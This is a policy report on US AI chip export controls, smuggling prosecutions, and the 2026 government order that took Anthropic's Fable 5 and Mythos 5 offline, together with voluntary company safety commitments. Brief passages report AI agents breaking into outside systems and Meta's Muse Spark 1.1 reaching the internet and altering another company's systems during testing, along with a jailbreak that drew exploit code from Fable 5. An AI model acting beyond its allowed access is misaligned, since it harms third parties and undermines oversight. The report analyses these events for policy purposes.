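Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures attached to it have a good chance of becoming law. But congressional leaders can remove them before the final vote. In December 2025 they left out a proposal to give American buyers priority in buying advanced chips.

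### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

Limits on finished chips matter less if China can make equivalent ones. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell them to China since 2019. Chinese factories use older machines, which have to print the finest layers in several passes. This makes each chip slower to produce and defects more likely.

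Those older machines also come from foreign companies, ASML and Japan's Nikon. Japanese companies also supply much of the equipment for coating, etching and cleaning silicon. When BIS restricted American equipment in October 2022, Chinese factories could still order from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. American officials reached an informal agreement with both governments in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch controls on the more advanced of ASML's older machines followed in September, 11 months after the American restrictions.

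Chinese buyers used the time to stockpile chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Not all of the increase was stockpiling, because some of the machines filled older orders that ASML had been unable to deliver. The machines can keep making chips for years.

Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to restrict exports of Dutch and Japanese machines itself, since they contain American technology. BIS extended the rule to more equipment in December 2024 but exempted countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Pressure may get allies to adopt matching controls faster, but it also gives their companies a reason to design American parts out of their products. The MATCH Act in the defence bill is a compromise on this point. McGuire said its drafters had softened it, but that it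 would still ban the use of US technology in several important machines that suppliers may now sell to China.

### How many chips smugglers move

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the researchers had to start from publicly reported smuggling and make assumptions about how much went unreported.

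The Financial Times studied a shorter period, the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews. It found that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China. At the reported price of about half a million dollars for an eight-chip server, that is about 16,000 chips, or roughly 65,000 a year. The figure is a minimum because the newspaper counted only the sales it could trace.

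Prosecutions provide more reliable detail about individual schemes, though they reveal only the smugglers whom investigators caught.

| Case | What prosecutors say | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas, announced December 2025 | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia chips | Guilty pleas; officials seized $50 million in chips and cash |
| Four people in Florida and elsewhere, November 2025 | Exported chips illegally between September 2023 and November 2025 | Arrests |
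| People linked to the server maker Super Micro, March 2026 | Diverted $2.5 billion in Nvidia technology | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, two people not in custody |
| A second case of servers probably from Super Micro, 2026 | Three people planned to send servers to China through Thailand | Charges |

The Wire China and MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) describe the Texas case. The Department of Justice describes the Florida case, and CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes the route through Thailand.

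The $2.5 billion case would involve 40,000 to 67,000 chips, assuming an eight-chip server sells for $300,000 to $500,000. If the charges are accurate, one network moved several times as many chips as the think tank's low estimate for all of 2024, though it may have taken longer than a year.

Prosecutors announced the Texas case on December 8, 2025, the same day Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s. If officials seem likely to legalise a product soon, smugglers have less reason to fear long sentences, and allies have less reason to police the trade.

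### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. On December 8, 2026, a court unsealed an updated indictment in a $2.5 billion case, in which the Justice Department alleged that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China. AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation against the company so far.

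Prosecutors say Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, worked with Megaspeed to pay for servers and arrange their shipment. They accuse two men connected with Super Micro of buying the servers through another company to hide the real customers. The defendants allegedly sent the real servers to China, then showed dummy servers to inspectors who came to count the equipment. One of the two men, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. Shao is believed to be in China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

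Congress took up the matter after reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. House members questioned him in private for 11 hours on December 1. In a statement that day, he said he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he acknowledged during the questioning that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News, 2026, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*). Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

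The senators who questioned Huang two days later also blamed the government. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why officials had let Nvidia put security at risk. A Republican senator demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could show whether and when officials warned the company about Megaspeed.

About two years passed between the start of the Commerce Department's investigation and the allegation in court. Officials can ban a chip the day they publish a rule, but finding out that a buyer has evaded it has taken far longer. Prosecutors say that in July 2025, even after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off, Liaw was urging Shao to order 256 servers.

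### Chinese chip output and developers' complaints

China's own production of AI chips has been well below demand. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C has less computing power than an H200. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by early 2026, according to *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026).

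Chinese factories could also make fewer AI chips than Huawei's past output suggests. Government officials told the think tank CSIS that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than two million processor dies, the main component of Huawei's AI chips, for buyers acting on Huawei's behalf. Huawei could assemble AI chips from that stock after the supply stopped. High-speed memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024, is another bottleneck.

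Chinese developers have complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In a December 2025 report, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

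Tencent's president, by contrast, told investors in May 2025 that the company already had enough chips to train several more generations of models. Tencent had good reason to reassure its investors, and a developer whose model lags behind its competitors has a reason to blame its equipment. The statements by DeepSeek and Alibaba are still fairly good evidence, because they come from different companies and describe specific effects. Smugglers' customers also paid well above American prices, which they would be unlikely to do if legal chips met their needs.

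### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese models trail the best American ones, and China has fewer advanced chips. These facts alone don't show that the controls caused the lag. Chinese developers were already behind when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, weeks after the first rule and before it could have affected their models. American companies had also started earlier and had more money to spend on data centres.

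The small lag does not prove that the controls failed, either. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that BIS left uncontrolled until October 2023. The model is good evidence that skilled engineers can do a lot with limited hardware, but weak evidence about the later, stricter rules. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, which may keep the lag short even when chips are scarce.

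A better test would compare Chinese developers with and without access to the chips. The H200 decision might have allowed this comparison, but Beijing complicated it. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, January 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200. This is consistent with the reported orders for two million, because Chinese companies may want Nvidia's chips while their government wants them to buy from Huawei. Some of the shortage may therefore be Beijing's choice.

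Export controls on chips cannot reliably prevent one large training run. If the 140,000 chips in the median smuggling estimate were all H100s in one place, running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. The chips actually went to many different buyers, but a well-funded company could train a frontier-sized model with a fraction of that number, especially as some leading models now need less than 10^26 operations. The controls are more likely to reduce how many experiments a company can try and how many customers or AI agents it can serve, as Lin described.

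On this evidence, the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, mainly since 2024. Nobody has shown by how many months.

### Buying time and speeding self-sufficiency

Supporters argue that even a modest delay is valuable. If Chinese developers take longer to match a dangerous American model and publish the weights, software companies have more time to fix the flaws such a model can find. A larger American lead also weakens one argument against American safeguards, which is that any pause would let China take the lead.

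Opponents reply that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and called the controls a failure. Nvidia profits from sales to China, so he is not neutral, but a company that cannot rely on American chips does have a reason to buy inferior Chinese ones, and its orders pay for better designs. However, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says that earlier openness, while bringing American companies revenue, also helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

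China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and set ambitious targets for domestic production in 2015. The controls probably strengthened this effort, but removing them would not end it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China will not solve its hardest equipment problem until after the working deadline of the end of 2027. The delay from the controls therefore matters more over the next year than the push toward self-sufficiency, though the push may matter more for safeguards that have to work in the 2030s.

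Even perfect export controls on chips would not restrict how the most advanced companies develop AI. American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford, and the H200 rule protects their supply. The rule does not require them to test models, secure model weights or report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into outside systems in 2026, trained those agents in the United States, the country the controls are meant to keep ahead.

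Suppose the controls lengthened the open-weight lag from six months to nine. A capability released in December 2026 would then appear in a freely downloadable model in September 2027 instead of June. An order to withdraw the original model could be useful for three months longer, but only if an official had the power to issue it.

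## Using existing government powers to hold back a model

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline within hours. Officials had until then applied those controls mainly to chips, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models. That summer the administration also got OpenAI to limit a release and completed a secret procedure for reviewing new models. These events test how far a government can go with powers it already has.

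### Executive Order 14409

The administration's interest in reviewing models dates from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to prepare a review system. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, would measure models' hacking abilities with classified tests. Its director would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

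Officials first planned on 90 days but cut the period to 30 to win over sceptical companies, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. The 30 days come before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. Trump's order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have exclusive access, so a model could stay within a small group for much longer than a month.

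In the review, officials test only for hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also rules out reading the review section as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic.

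The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. R Street, a think tank, reports that they were down worldwide by midnight. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

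| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order | |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 7 |
| June 12 | Commerce Department imposes controls; both models go offline | 3 |
| June 26 | Government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | 14 |
| June 30 | Government lifts the controls; Fable 5 returns the next day | 4 |
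| July 8 | Axios reports that OpenAI may release GPT-5.6 broadly | 8 |
| August 3 | White House confirms that the review framework is final | 26 |

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. By his account, a partner that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

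Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It added that applying the same standard to all developers would stop almost every new release, because none can yet prevent every jailbreak.

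Anthropic later tested the claim. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

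The danger was probably much smaller than Sacks suggested. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and the government has not published its evidence. But other researchers could easily check Anthropic's claim that Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, so the company is unlikely to have invented it. The government also lifted the controls after a fix aimed at that one technique. Still, officials could not have been sure on a Friday afternoon that the danger was small, and a brief halt while experts investigate is a reasonable use of an emergency power.

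### What Anthropic did to get the models back

Working with officials, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless coding work. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

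The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. So within three weeks, officials had obtained a promise of pre-release review from a leading developer. But these commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic could later withdraw them. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

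### A request to OpenAI and a secret framework

Officials held back the next model without a letter. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

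The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing and Altman's evident reluctance support this. But OpenAI had another reason to cooperate. It was already preparing to lobby for mandatory evaluations, as one of its executives had told Politico.

The review framework was ready on time, but few people have read it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that an official had confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but still unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

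The next day, representatives of more than ten companies discussed the text at the White House. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that only the companies present learned the details, and that it was unclear afterwards whether the text was finished. The national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries shared the lead. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to ask which standards the government was using.

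The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers for early access to models.

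### Is using a model online an export?

Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Whether the rule covers someone in Toronto typing a question into Fable 5 depends on what Anthropic is considered to have exported.

Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest case of controlled technology, because anyone who has them has the technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers who could fix the problem. Officials could also treat particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer.

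Remote access to a model is the weakest basis for using export controls, because BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's best possible reply. Through distillation, a foreign company can train its own model on the answers it gets online, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay points out that the rules already deal with a similar problem. The deemed-export rule does not apply to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the original source code.

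Lutnick's letter also fits poorly with the rule it cites, which concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries such as China and Russia, because he applied it to foreign nationals from every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that letters of this kind usually restrict sales to particular buyers, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Lutnick also cited a part of the 2018 export statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. That part gives the government more discretion, but the government would still have to show that there was an export.

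### Courts, licensing and free speech

No court settled these questions in June. Court review of export controls is limited, but a company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead. Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, and courts usually dismiss a case when there is no longer anything to stop. Officials can therefore rely on the same doubtful theory again. A developer that needs their goodwill for its next release also has little reason to challenge them over past restrictions.

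A general licensing system would be harder to defend in court than a letter to one company. Trump cited no statute on AI in his order, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory system that lacked a statute behind it. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency takes a step of vast economic or political importance, and deciding who may release frontier models would probably be such a step. The president can ask every developer to submit its models for review, but he probably can't require it.

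The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is another limit. In a 2000 case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. That argument is weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads, than for a model's answers. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance, but they have sometimes accepted licensing when officials must decide quickly and a judge can promptly review the decision. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, with its 45-day limit and quick hearing, would have a better chance on this point than a secret framework with no public right of appeal.

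### Fast, forceful and unpredictable

Lutnick needed only one letter, which took effect far faster than anything in the legislative record. California's SB 53 took about a year to bind anyone, and the EU's power to withdraw a model took more than five years. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the letter but obeyed it, as would be expected of a company that could face criminal penalties for breaking export law.

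R Street objects that export controls work only where officials can inspect a physical item, and that a model on the internet has no serial number or warehouse. This is a good criticism of sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do. It is less convincing as a criticism of stopping a model altogether, because officials can find the company that runs the model and order it to switch the model off.

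The same speed makes the power hard to predict. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. This is bad for safety as well as business, since engineers cannot build safeguards to a standard that officials have not set. It also harms customers. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to trace every tool, including automated ones, that might send requests to a restricted model.

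Favouritism is a more serious worry. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February and was still fighting the company in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The delay of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence that the government was not simply targeting Anthropic. Still, OpenAI could keep serving selected partners, while Anthropic lost products that its customers were already using. The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other party's. Voters might never find out, because the framework is secret.

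Large developers may not mind such a system much. They help officials write the rules and can expect early access, as Just Security argues, while smaller competitors have to guess how to become trusted partners.

Few of the critics want to deny the government this power altogether. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and asks for public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Even on the night it lost its models, Anthropic called for a transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe releases. A statute could meet these demands and still let the government act quickly, as long as the review came after an emergency order took effect.

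Until then, the United States can use an existing power to halt American models running on their developers' servers, and this power is available well before the working deadline of the end of 2027. It is much less dependable than a statute. Three months after the Fable order, the same president was calling warnings about AI a hoax, and nobody can make an administration use the power if it doesn't want to.

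### Once the weights are public

Everything officials did in June depended on Anthropic and OpenAI keeping control of their models. On July 16 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) discusses as a case for American policymakers. A letter from Lutnick to Moonshot could not have been effective, because the company is in China and had already published the weights.

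Export law is also poorly suited to holding back a model. A Chinese company that publishes its own model exports nothing from the United States. The rules also exempt widely available software, so an American model could become exempt once enough people had downloaded it. To hold back an American open-weight model, officials would have to act before its release, but the August framework leaves open models out (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

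In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) considers this exemption a mistake. Meta hosted Muse Spark 1.1 on its own servers and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. During security testing, version 1.1 had reached the internet and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no reason to test version 1.1, which Meta can still correct, but skip version 1.2, which Meta can't correct once the weights are public.

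MacCarthy also thinks a ban on a dangerous open model could work better than critics expect. Most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A ban would drive the model underground, as bans do with stolen credit cards, and keep it out of ordinary businesses. It would do less to stop a small group of attackers, who need only one copy and can sometimes remove the safeguards in minutes. For users outside the US, he suggests cooperating with China, but no American official can order China to cooperate.

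Any ban would also have to withstand legal challenges. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little legal room to regulate open-weight models.

Holding back a model can help only for a short time. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, depending on the measure, according to Lawfare. On that estimate, open-weight models would match Fable 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. A 30-day government review would take up a seventh to a quarter of that lead. This may be worthwhile if software companies spend the month repairing flaws, and the June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. Keeping a model offline for a year would mostly deprive legitimate users of it.

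Meanwhile, American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the companies using them for their low prices and good performance. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

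Officials could do part of this without Congress, because the government can set conditions for its own contractors. Harvard Law Review considers an existing executive order on technology from foreign adversaries a bad basis for the Fable controls because it targets imports, but the order would suit Chinese models better. These measures protect American users from a model that might be insecure or unreliable, but they don't stop a hacker in another country from using the same model against an American hospital. They also become harder to carry out as companies build more products on the models.

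### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In early December the government tried to hold back research inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, Digg, 2026).

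The companies did only part of what the NSA had reportedly asked. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

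The August framework was of little use here, because it deals with access to a model before the developer shares it with others. The danger came from results a company could produce with a model it had never released. Export law might have helped a little, because it covers unpublished technical information more clearly than it covers online access. BIS could perhaps have required a licence before the companies showed the attacks to foreign employees, but it could not have used export law to stop American employees from continuing the research.

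The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the work. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If open-weight models gain the same ability in four to seven months, secrecy will protect the findings for about that long. Replacing encryption takes far longer. In 2022 the White House gave federal agencies until 2035 to move most of their systems to methods that can withstand quantum computers.

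## Getting companies to commit themselves

A company can adopt a safeguard faster than any government can impose one, because its chief executive can hold back a model within hours. Voluntary commitments are meant to make such decisions predictable by announcing them in advance. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and calls these commitments the mechanism that operates in practice for the most capable systems, although their institutional design is the weakest of the six.

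A promise is easy for a company to make, but it works as a safeguard only if the company still keeps it when a model is ready for release and a competitor is close behind.

### From wording to consequences

| Step | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A date and a test that an outsider could apply | Undefined words such as "robust" |
| Publication | The full text, with all earlier versions | A summary or a press release |
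| Internal authority | A named person or committee able to stop a release | A safety team that can only advise |
| Outside checks | Reviewers who see internal evidence and may publish their views | The company grades itself |
| Revision | Advance notice and written reasons | A limit that loosens just before a model reaches it |
| Consequences of breach | A body that can impose a cost | Embarrassment only |

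Nobody can tell whether a company has broken a vaguely worded promise. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, to be used over four years. The pledge was unusually exact, but OpenAI published no figures to check it against. Ten months later it dissolved the team, and people who knew the team's work told reporters that it had never received close to a fifth.

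An exact threshold can also fail if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, required the company to add stricter protections if a model gained certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) later reported that some models had clearly come near these thresholds, but that its tests could not settle whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

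Someone inside the company also needs the authority to block a release. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse the decision. The value of this arrangement depends on whether the board hears about disagreements before the release.

Rost uses a definition of accountability in which outsiders can observe what a company does, and a competent body can demand a justification and impose consequences. Most AI commitments allow some observation and little else. California's SB 53 goes further by letting the state fine large developers that don't follow the frameworks they publish under the law.

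However, OpenAI and Anthropic keep those legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. It left the practices that go beyond the law in its older Preparedness Framework. A company could therefore break a voluntary promise without breaking the law.

### The White House commitments of 2023

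Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

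Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point if its public documents showed that it had met the indicator by the end of 2024.

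The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Across the three indicators on this topic, the 16 companies together earned about eight of 48 possible points. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any. The other eleven included Meta and Nvidia.

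The weights may have been better protected than the low score suggests, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had chosen to disclose, and a company may keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 16 also hardly develop models and had few weights to protect. But seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so the public cannot tell a company that kept its promise quietly from one that ignored it.

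Even if a company scored perfectly, the commitments might not have changed anything, since it might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months on what they did for each promise and what they would have done without it. They also want more precisely worded commitments that suit each company's business.

### The Seoul commitments and company ratings

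At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

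This deadline made part of the promise easy to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the summit. The eight without one included IBM, Samsung and France's Mistral AI. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had published theirs within days of the Paris meeting, which is good evidence that the date influenced them. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six months to publish it.

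It is harder to judge whether companies comply with what they have published. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled as experimental, and published the first safety document for it several weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the Seoul text gave nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

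Outside ratings are a partial substitute. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or D−. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but independent experts did the grading. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates risk management, also gave low scores in 2025, the highest being 35% for Anthropic.

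### How three developers revised their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit or within days of it, and have since rewritten them several times.

| Developer | Loosened | Tightened | Conditional on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause; turned some security goals into advice for the whole industry | Regular risk reports, with outside review for the most capable models | Will follow the industry-wide advice if it is confident that rivals do |
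| OpenAI | May release "high risk" models with safeguards; stopped tracking persuasion | Covers misaligned models in internal use | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them |
| Google DeepMind | No major promise, but its wording was cautious from the start | Added manipulation, resistance to shutdown and reviews of internal use | May adopt some measures only if other developers do |

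Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them between February and July 2026. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Days later, the company applied the standard to a model for the first time. That timing gives outsiders reason to be suspicious of the change, even if the original standard was unrealistic.

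The February 2026 version made a much larger change by dropping Anthropic's pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research.

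*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. The company also promised to match a competitor's protections if they work better and cost about the same. But it now describes defence against the most capable hackers as something the whole industry should do, and many of its remaining plans are public goals on which it will grade itself.

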